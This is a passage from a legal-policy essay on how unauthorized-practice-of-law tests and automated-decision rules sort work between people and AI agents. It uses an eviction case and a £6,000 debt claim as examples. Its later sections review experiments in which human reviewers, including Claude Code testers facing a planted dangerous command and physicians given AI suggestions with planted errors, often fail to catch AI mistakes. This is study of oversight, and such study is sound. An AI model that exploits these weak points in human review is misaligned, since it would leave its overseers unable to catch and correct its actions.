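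Eviction cases show another difficulty with asking what lawyers ordinarily do. According to a 2021 report that the NAACP cited, more than 99 percent of defendants in South Carolina's eviction cases have no lawyer, so lawyers there do not ordinarily choose a tenant's defense. A court would probably answer that lawyers do so elsewhere, or that they do similar work for landlords. But the court would then be choosing which lawyers and clients to count, and it could not base that choice on custom.

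### Judgment as whatever machines cannot do

Simon and colleagues welcome *Lola* partly because they think it rejected such appeals to tradition. If a computer can sort documents by search term, it no longer matters that young lawyers have always done the sorting. That is a real advantage of the machine test. The trouble starts when someone uses the test to decide which tasks people must keep, which was not the issue in a dispute about overtime. The argument would then run as follows:

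1. If a machine could do a task entirely, the task does not take professional judgment.
2. People must keep a task only if it takes professional judgment.
3. So people need not keep any task that a machine could do entirely.
4. As AI improves, machines can do tasks entirely that they could not do before.
5. So each gain in AI's abilities removes the reason for people to keep some task.

The first step is a broad reading of what Pooler wrote about document review. The second is not in her opinion, but anyone who treats the machine test as a guide to which work people must keep has to accept it. The rest of the argument follows from these two steps.

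A rule built on this argument would have no effect. It would reserve for people only the decisions that machines cannot make, which nobody could hand over anyway. Once a machine could make a decision, and a rule might be useful, the test would no longer reserve that decision for people.

Suppose a model learns to judge the landlord's offer as well as a good housing lawyer can. The tenant may still want someone who must keep her secrets and who could lose a license for giving careless advice. She might also prefer to talk to a person about losing her home. These reasons remain because none of them depended on the model being bad at the task. The second step is wrong to treat skill as the only reason to keep a person involved.

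The test becomes circular at its first step. To decide whether a machine has done the lawyer's task "entirely", a court must first decide what the task consists of, and that requires knowing what professional judgment adds. A model that recommends the heating defense has done the entire task if the task is to name a plausible defense, but it may not have if the task includes asking whether the tenant ever told the landlord about the heating, noticing that she seems unsure, and taking responsibility for the advice.

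A defender of the test could avoid the circularity by comparing results. If tenants advised by the model did as well as similar tenants advised by lawyers, the court could say, without defining judgment, that the model had done the task. That measurement would be useful, but the argument would still not be a good guide to which work people should keep, because the measurement would only show more clearly how much the model could take over.

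### What it costs to avoid the circle

The difficult-question test is partly circular because it depends on whether a question requires a trained legal mind. Justice Matson's experienced-layperson standard mostly avoids this problem, since a court can apply it without first deciding which work belongs to lawyers. The court could even hear evidence from experienced housing counselors about which defenses they find hard.

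This test measures difficulty, which is a poor guide to whether a person should be involved. Most experienced laypeople may be unable to work out how much rent a tenant owes under a complicated subsidy formula, but a well-tested program could do it reliably. Deciding whether to give up an apartment may involve no difficult law, yet it is the decision that will affect the tenant most.

McGowan objects to comparing lawyers with laypeople at all. He points out that people learn by doing, and that a license does not prove that a lawyer can do a particular job. Under the usual rules, a new lawyer who has never seen an eviction case may choose the tenant's defense, while a counselor who has seen hundreds may not. He mainly criticizes Florida's test, which depends on what the "average citizen" knows, and Michigan's, which refers to "ordinary intelligence." His criticism applies less to Matson's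 test, because Matson's imaginary layperson already has some experience. But Matson's only answer to the point about new lawyers was that courts supervise them.

McGowan would replace the definitions with a statute that lets anyone sell legal help if they are competent to give it. Courts already use a similar standard in malpractice cases, where they compare a lawyer with a reasonably prudent practitioner who can do the job. Under his draft, courts would presume lawyers competent unless evidence showed otherwise. A nonlawyer would first have to produce some evidence of competence, such as evidence that other nonlawyers do the same work well. Providers who planned to learn on the job would have to tell the customer in writing and say whether they would charge for the time spent learning.

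This proposal is not circular, because a court can ask whether the counselor handles eviction defenses well without deciding whether they are legal work. However, it would require much more evidence than the existing tests do, and a small provider might struggle to pay for it. Like Matson's yardstick, it is also limited because competence is a reason to let a machine do a task, but a competent machine may still be the wrong choice.

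The personal-advice test is easier to apply because people can observe whether someone is advising a particular client. Pooler quotes a 1992 New York ruling that an article about psychiatric patients' right to refuse treatment was not law practice, since practicing law means giving advice "directed to particular clients." The ruling did not depend on how hard the subject was or whether lawyers usually write such articles.

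However, the test also covers trivial help. *Ethically Speaking*, an article on Wyoming law, describes a range of advice, from telling someone that he may turn right on a red light to judging whether he has a malpractice claim. Both are personal advice about the law, but the article accepts that the traffic-light remark should not lead to an injunction. A court that wants to excuse the remark needs another test, such as difficulty.

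The District of Columbia has tried to solve this by limiting law practice to "a client relationship of trust or reliance." Its rule presumes that certain work, such as preparing legal documents, is law practice, but lets providers rebut that by showing that there was no such relationship or that they claimed no legal competence. Nebraska adopted similar wording. Federal Trade Commission staff also recommended it to Connecticut, which declined it.

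McGowan thinks the change helps a little but leaves the definition too broad, because customers also trust real estate agents, accountants and bank clerks. He would ask whether the work can be checked against objective criteria. If brake pads are safe above a known thickness and unsafe below it, a mechanic has no real discretion over whether to replace them, even if the driver knows little about brakes.

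A tenant or a court can check the counselor's answer about the number of days' notice, just as they could check the thickness of a brake pad. They have no such way to check advice on whether the tenant should accept the landlord's offer. A helper whose advice nobody can check has more power over the customer, and that is a better reason for regulation than the fact that the advice was personal.

The retained responsibility test avoids circularity because it depends on who directs the case and answers for it. However, it does not determine what that person may delegate. A lawyer could satisfy the test while letting the counselor advise the tenant on the landlord's offer, and regulators would have to decide whether that was wise. The test also does not help a tenant who has no lawyer, since there is no one to retain responsibility.

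The scrivener rule, the incidental test and a clearly written task list are not circular either. But the scrivener rule can stop a helper from pointing out a mistake, the incidental test has little connection with skill, and a list goes out of date. South Carolina's list also leaves out a simple task, typing the tenant's own words, so a volunteer who wanted to do that would probably have to rely on the scrivener rule.

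### Deciding without a definition

Some courts see no need to choose among these tests. In 1992 the South Carolina Supreme Court called a single, comprehensive definition of law practice "neither practicable nor wise" and said it would decide actual disputes instead. It held the same view in 2017, writing that "[t]he absence of a precise definition is deliberate" (quoted in Eberle 2020, *Unauthorized Practice of Law in South Carolina*).

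The best argument for this approach is that a court can weigh several facts together, while each of the seven tests depends on only one. A court did this in its 2024 ruling on the NAACP's program. The volunteers would take twelve hours of training in four parts, passing a test after each and then a final exam. They would be unpaid, so they would have little reason to go beyond their instructions. An experienced housing lawyer had reviewed the manual, and lawyers would meet the volunteers to check the information they were giving. The court found that volunteers who kept to these limits would not be practicing law, and it let the program start as a pilot, which will last three years according to the ABA Journal's *NAACP-trained nonlawyers may provide limited advice to tenants facing eviction*.

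No single test would have led to that result. The personal-advice test would have blocked the program, because the volunteers, like Upsolve's in New York, tell particular people which defenses they might have. The South Carolina court's wording is odd, since training and supervision make advice safer without changing what kind of advice it is. But the decision seems sensible. The court said tenants' unmet need for legal help could not justify the program by itself, because bad advice could leave them worse off.

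The usual objection is that people cannot obey a rule that a court will announce only afterward. In South Carolina, though, anyone interested may ask the state supreme court for a ruling in advance, as the NAACP did. The state's statute also bars prosecutors from bringing criminal charges unless the court has already defined that type of conduct as unauthorized practice. With such a procedure, James Conway could have found out, before anyone asked a court to punish him, whether he was allowed to answer the truck farmer's questions.

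Asking first is slow, though. The NAACP began with a federal lawsuit, according to the Stanford brief, but in August 2023 the judge declined to decide it because the state's law was unclear. The organization then had to petition the state's highest court and answer its questions about training, supervision and data. An organization planning to help many tenants can reasonably do this, but a counselor whose one customer has ten days to file an answer cannot.

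Scholars have criticized the vagueness of these laws for other reasons. Eberle writes that the only clear thing about unauthorized practice in South Carolina is that it is unlawful. The Stanford brief argues that broad definitions make even court clerks reluctant to give people basic legal information, for fear of breaking the law. Spahn (2018), in *Is Your Artificial Intelligence Guilty of the Unauthorized Practice of Law?*, points out that such an uncertain concept can lead to severe penalties. He also recounts that the American Bar Association gave up on its own definition in March 2003, about six months after publishing a draft, and that its task force advised the states to use "common sense."

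McGowan calls the state definitions "defiantly ambiguous" and explains that a vague law is easy for legislators and judges to write but leaves everyone else to work out what it means. A counselor could hire a lawyer to find out whether he may help the tenant, but many lawyers would hedge so much that he would learn little. Vagueness also gives officials more discretion, which they can use against a low-priced competitor who has harmed nobody.

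Yet McGowan does not want a precise definition either. He distinguishes a rule, such as a speed limit of 75 miles per hour, from a standard, such as "drive safely." A rule takes more work to write well but is easy to apply, while a standard leaves most of the work until someone has to apply it. He thinks standards usually suit legal services better because the services vary so much, and he would keep fixed rules for a few matters, such as who may appear in court. He objects that the definitions are too vague to work as rules and distract judges from asking whether the customer needs protection.

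McGowan and the South Carolina court agree on more than their language suggests, since both want judges to look at the facts of each service. They disagree about whether judges should also have to say what they are looking for. McGowan would have judges look for competence, and a provider who knew this could at least start collecting evidence of it. The South Carolina court has given reasons in each case but has not said how much each counts. Nobody can tell from the NAACP ruling whether the program would have failed if training had lasted six hours instead of twelve, or if the volunteers had charged $10.

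A court can also combine the two approaches, as the Minnesota Supreme Court did in Conway's case. Matson defended a flexible standard for tax questions but repeated a firm rule that no layperson may draft another person's will except in a dire emergency. The combination makes sense because tax returns are common and mistakes in them often come to light during the taxpayer's life, whereas a mistake in a will may appear only after the person who could explain it has died.

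People can probably apply narrow rules more consistently than general ones, as the 89 percent agreement between the researchers who labeled chatbot answers suggests. But the first provider of a new kind of help has to act without narrow rules or pay for the lawsuit that produces them.

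## Can the tests say which decisions AI agents must leave to people?

Courts developed their tests for unauthorized practice to decide whether a task requires a licensed person, not whether it requires a human being. A juror needs no license or legal training, yet no court would let a computer program serve on a jury. A patent agent needs a license, but a government could in principle license an AI system that passed the same exam. The tests would then provide no reason for a person to still take part.

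### Licensing an AI system

Utah has come close to licensing an AI system. In January 2026 it began letting Doctronic's software renew prescriptions on its own. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the software's output for the first 250 patients, and some cases go automatically to a person. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software can renew only drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, for up to 90 days at a time. In the first five months, the reviewing clinicians agreed with most of its recommendations.

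The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes prescription renewals much as a court applying the scrivener rule might, calling them "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics." Many renewals probably are administrative. But deciding whether a patient with depression should stay on the same drug for three more months can take medical judgment, even if the state calls the decision administrative.

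In May 2025 the SRA authorized Garfield.Law, an English law firm whose AI helps businesses recover unpaid debts. The firm holds the license. Irish Legal News reported that named solicitors remain responsible for everything the system produces and that the firm must carry insurance. This is the same retained-responsibility test as in *Mazur*, except that the delegate is software.

Other projects are more cautious. IAALS and the Duke Center on Law & Tech's *Non-Prosecution Policy Toolkit* (2026) is for American regulators willing to promise not to enforce unauthorized-practice rules against certain services. The rules stay in place, so a later regulator could withdraw the promise. Britain's AI Growth Lab offers 10 to 12 legal providers up to nine months of advice on how existing rules apply to their AI, according to MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment*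 (2026).

Regulators could go further by testing legal AI systems and exempting those that pass. That would address much of the argument for licensing lawyers, since a regulator can examine a system, withdraw its approval and make its supplier pay for mistakes.

### A £6,000 debt in eight steps

Garfield handles debts of up to £10,000, and its clients have started more than 600 claims, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Its AI drafts claim forms, settlement letters and replies to the other side's documents, and Garfield charges £2 a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025).

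Suppose another English firm gives an AI agent more freedom to do the same work. A joiner says a café owes him £6,000 for a new counter, and the agent runs his claim from start to finish. The table applies the two tests that best avoid circularity. For the difficult-question test, the experienced layperson is a credit controller, someone who chases unpaid invoices for a living. Under the retained-responsibility test, the solicitor may delegate every step, so the last column lists the supervision the SRA's guidance would probably require.

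| Step | Difficult-question test | Retained responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the contract, invoice and emails | Agent | Solicitor checks a sample |
| 2. Calculate the debt and interest | Agent, unless the contract is unclear | Solicitor checks a sample |
| 3. Decide whether the joiner has a good claim | Lawyer, if the café has complained about the counter | Agent refers unusual cases to the solicitor |
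| 4. Send a letter demanding payment | Agent | Solicitor approves the template |
| 5. File the claim | Agent, if step 3 raised no hard question | Solicitor sets the process and checks a sample |
| 6. Answer the café's defense | Lawyer, if the defense raises a hard legal question | Solicitor approves the answer |
| 7. Propose a settlement | Agent, unless the amount depends on a hard legal question | Solicitor sets limits in advance |
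| 8. Accept the café's offer of £4,500 | Agent, on the same condition | Solicitor makes sure the joiner has agreed |

Under the difficult-question test, a lawyer must handle steps 3 and 6 when they raise hard legal questions, but the reason for requiring a lawyer disappears if a model can answer those questions as well as a lawyer can.

Step 8 has the same gap as the tenant's decision about her landlord's offer. If the café admits the debt but is short of cash, accepting £4,500 raises no hard legal question, so the test would let the agent decide. A solicitor would need the joiner's agreement because she acts on his instructions, and that requirement has nothing to do with who is licensed. The joiner has no license, so no test for licensed work could reserve the decision for him.

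### Reasons that would outlast better machines

Even if the agent came to do all eight steps better than any solicitor, there would still be some reasons to involve a person, but most of them justify less than they first seem to.

If an AI agent sues the wrong café, someone has to pay for the mistake, and a regulator needs someone to discipline. But a person can answer for a decision without making it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who plan Australian legislation, requires any law that automates government decisions to name someone with ultimate responsibility for them. Such a law typically treats each decision as that person's own, so a minister can be responsible for thousands of decisions she never saw.

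*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a stricter condition called tracing, which requires that a system's actions be traceable to a human who understood the system and could influence it. This rules out a minister who knows nothing about the software, but it doesn't require anyone to approve each decision. The need for an answerable person is a good reason to put someone competent in charge of the agent, but it does little to justify making her sign every claim.

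Irreversible harm seems a more direct reason to require a person's approval, but waiting for approval can also do irreversible harm. A settlement usually ends a dispute for good, so it makes sense to pause before accepting one. But if the joiner's deadline for suing expires at midnight and nobody can reach the solicitor, the claim survives only if it is filed without her approval. An airbag is a more extreme example, since it must inflate before a driver could approve it. A human check is worth the delay only if the person is likely to catch a mistake that would do more harm than the delay.

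The joiner's own goals are a better reason to leave the decision to him. He may prefer £4,500 this week to £6,000 next spring, or he may want the café to hire him again. A model might predict his preference correctly, but the money is his and he is entitled to choose, even if he chooses badly. He could make the choice in advance by telling the agent to accept any offer of at least £4,500 payable within 30 days, and then nobody would need to approve this one. If the café offered £3,000 and an order for a second counter, his instruction would not cover it and the agent should ask him. A solicitor's approval would not be a substitute, because she does not know how much he wants the order.

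The law firm's agent has no public authority, but the judge who decides the claim does, and people may reasonably want a judge they can hold accountable. That reason for requiring a person can't apply to every official act. An Australian law of 2011 already lets computer programs make some decisions about business names on an agency's behalf, and few applicants are likely to want a clerk to make them instead.

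The Australian guidance therefore separates decisions based on objective criteria from those that require judgment, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. Agencies should get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before automating the second kind. This distinction is close to the one between clerical work and professional judgment, but there is another reason for it. Parliamentary committees will ask whether a system would apply fixed criteria inflexibly to cases that deserve individual attention. That worry is serious for rule-based software but less so for a language model that can take unusual facts into account, so even this reason partly depends on what machines can do.

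### The credit score that decided a loan

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right applies no matter how accurate the software is.

A company could try to avoid this rule by having a person take the final step. The EU's Court of Justice, the CJEU, considered that problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had used them. The agency told her her score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers decided whom to lend to.

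In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA, the credit agency, argued that only the bank made the decision. The CJEU noted that the loan applicant would then be unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

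By this reasoning, the agent may be making the real decision in the joiner's settlement if the solicitor approves nearly everything it recommends, whatever the file records. But it is unclear how strongly a person must rely on software before the software counts as making the decision. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, so a court might rule differently on lenders who relied on them less.

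A high rate of agreement is also hard to interpret. Banks might follow a score because they have checked it carefully and found it reliable, or because nobody looks at anything else. The same is true of the clinicians in Utah who mostly agreed with Doctronic's system.

Article 22 also reserves less for people than its first sentence suggests. A company may automate a decision that is necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law with suitable safeguards permits. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can then demand human intervention and contest the result. In many cases, therefore, the rule requires human involvement only after the decision, and only if the person asks for it.

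### The letter nobody had read

An Australian case shows how a requirement for human thought can hurt the person it might seem to protect. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. An official named Celantano discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a computer system that produced letters from templates. He did not read the resulting letter before it went out.

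According to the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a payout figure of A$839,115.43, including interest, by January 30, 2015. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid in full on the last day. The tax office later said it had sent the letter by mistake and demanded nearly all the remaining interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant what Pintarich thought it meant, but he still lost. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. Celantano had not reached a conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much. There had been no decision, so the tax office was free to make one later.

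Justice Kerr dissented. He thought a court should ask whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letter by saying the official had meant something else. He also warned that the problem would become more common because automated systems were increasingly making decisions without "human mental processes". Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

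Kerr's approach is better for people who deal with automated agencies. Pintarich could not tell from the letter whether anyone had thought about it. The majority's rule also gives an agency little reason to make its staff think about the letters it sends, since it can disown an unwanted letter by showing that they did not. The CJEU looked at how the score affected the borrower, which is closer to Kerr's approach and puts the risk on the organization that chose the software.

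*Pintarich* concerned a power that a statute gave to officials, and the judges refused to consider arguments from contract law because Mr Pintarich's lawyers had raised them too late. If the law firm's AI agent emailed the café to accept £4,500, an English court would probably ask what the café could reasonably have understood, and the joiner might be bound even though no person had decided to accept.

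The Australian guidance now says that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. Where a legislature has given that authority, the problem in Pintarich would be avoided, but Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. In September 2026, Kate Chaney MP proposed one in a private member's bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, which responds to Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering debts from welfare recipients.

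### Do reviewers notice the mistakes?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment. Article 14, quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency toward "automatically relying or over-relying on the output." Recent experiments suggest that this awareness will not be enough to prevent over-reliance. The oversight requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, according to National Law Review.

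Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on whether people stop an AI agent's dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming, used to ask users to approve its commands one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, stopped the command. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

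A separate program that screens commands blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89.0 percent. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them to the program would have raised the total only to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic was defending its decision to ask for fewer approvals, and the testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not protecting their own code. But Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people pay little attention to individual requests. Users approve 97 percent of them, but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people seem to engage more with one substantial choice than with a long series of small ones.

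Doctors do better than Anthropic's testers, though they also miss a lot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. All had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions shown to half the group. Those physicians scored 73.3 percent on average, against 84.9 percent for the rest. The model is old, but because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, the result depends more on the doctors than on the model.

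A citation that seems to support an AI's answer can make review worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, look at an AI's answer and its citations, and then answer again. The AI raised accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, leading physicians to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These are small numbers, but the difference is large. This result matters for the joiner's claim because a solicitor checking step 3 would probably start with the emails that the agent cited.

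Two studies of pathologists look more reassuring. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists were misled into adopting its answer in 12 of those. That is 10 percent of the cases in which the AI was wrong, a more useful rate than the 0.2 percent of all observations. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether tumor cells made up more than 25 percent of the cells in a sample. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, while good advice corrected 29 mistakes. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

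These experts had made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, which may have helped them resist it. Experience helps too, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The most experienced readers were right 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

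### What a real sign-off requires

Better warnings can improve human review. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians again saw suggestions with planted errors, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw how accurate the model generally was and, for each case, a red, yellow or green rating based on the judgment of three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The physicians still made the decisions, but the AI-based ratings guided their attention, and a mistake that all the models shared could get a green rating.

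A person may add more by checking what the AI agents do not. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) studied teams of one human and several AI agents running laboratory experiments. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 59 and 68 percent of corrections involved more than one participant.

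In the joiner's case, suppose the café had emailed him that the counter was warped, and the agent overlooked the email at step 1. The claim form would look ordinary at step 5, and a solicitor who read only the form would approve it. She would be more likely to find the mistake if she asked the joiner whether the café was happy with the work.

Her sign-off is real if she could have noticed such a mistake and would have stopped the claim. For that she needs the original emails as well as the agent's summary, enough time to read them, and the freedom to say no. The firm can test this by occasionally giving her files with planted errors, before anything goes to court, and counting how many she catches. That count would be much more informative than her approval rate. If she catches few of the errors, her signature still identifies who is responsible, but the firm should not count it as protection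 for the client.

The same test can help decide how many agents she should supervise. The best current evidence comes from programmers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. The researchers then gave 16 developers a tool for planning the agents' work and seeing which agents needed attention. With it, they finished tasks 63 percent faster and supervised about one more agent at their busiest, but they did not feel significantly more in control or better able to redirect the agents.

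A developer can therefore keep roughly three or four agents busy, which may be more than anyone can check. Long and colleagues cite estimates that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute, while a person reading carefully gets through 20 to 40. At those speeds, a minute of one agent's work takes three and a half to ten minutes to read, so a person reading every line could not keep up with even one agent working continuously.

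A solicitor needs to read only some of the work, so the number of agents she can supervise depends on how many decisions need her attention and how long each takes. Suppose she has six hours a day for review, and each agent prepares 12 claims and three settlements a day. If she spends five minutes on each claim and 20 on each settlement, each agent takes two hours of her day, so she can supervise three. If she checks only a quarter of the claims, she can supervise four. But if the planted errors show that she needs 15 minutes with a claim to notice a missing complaint, she can supervise only one agent if she is to review every claim properly.
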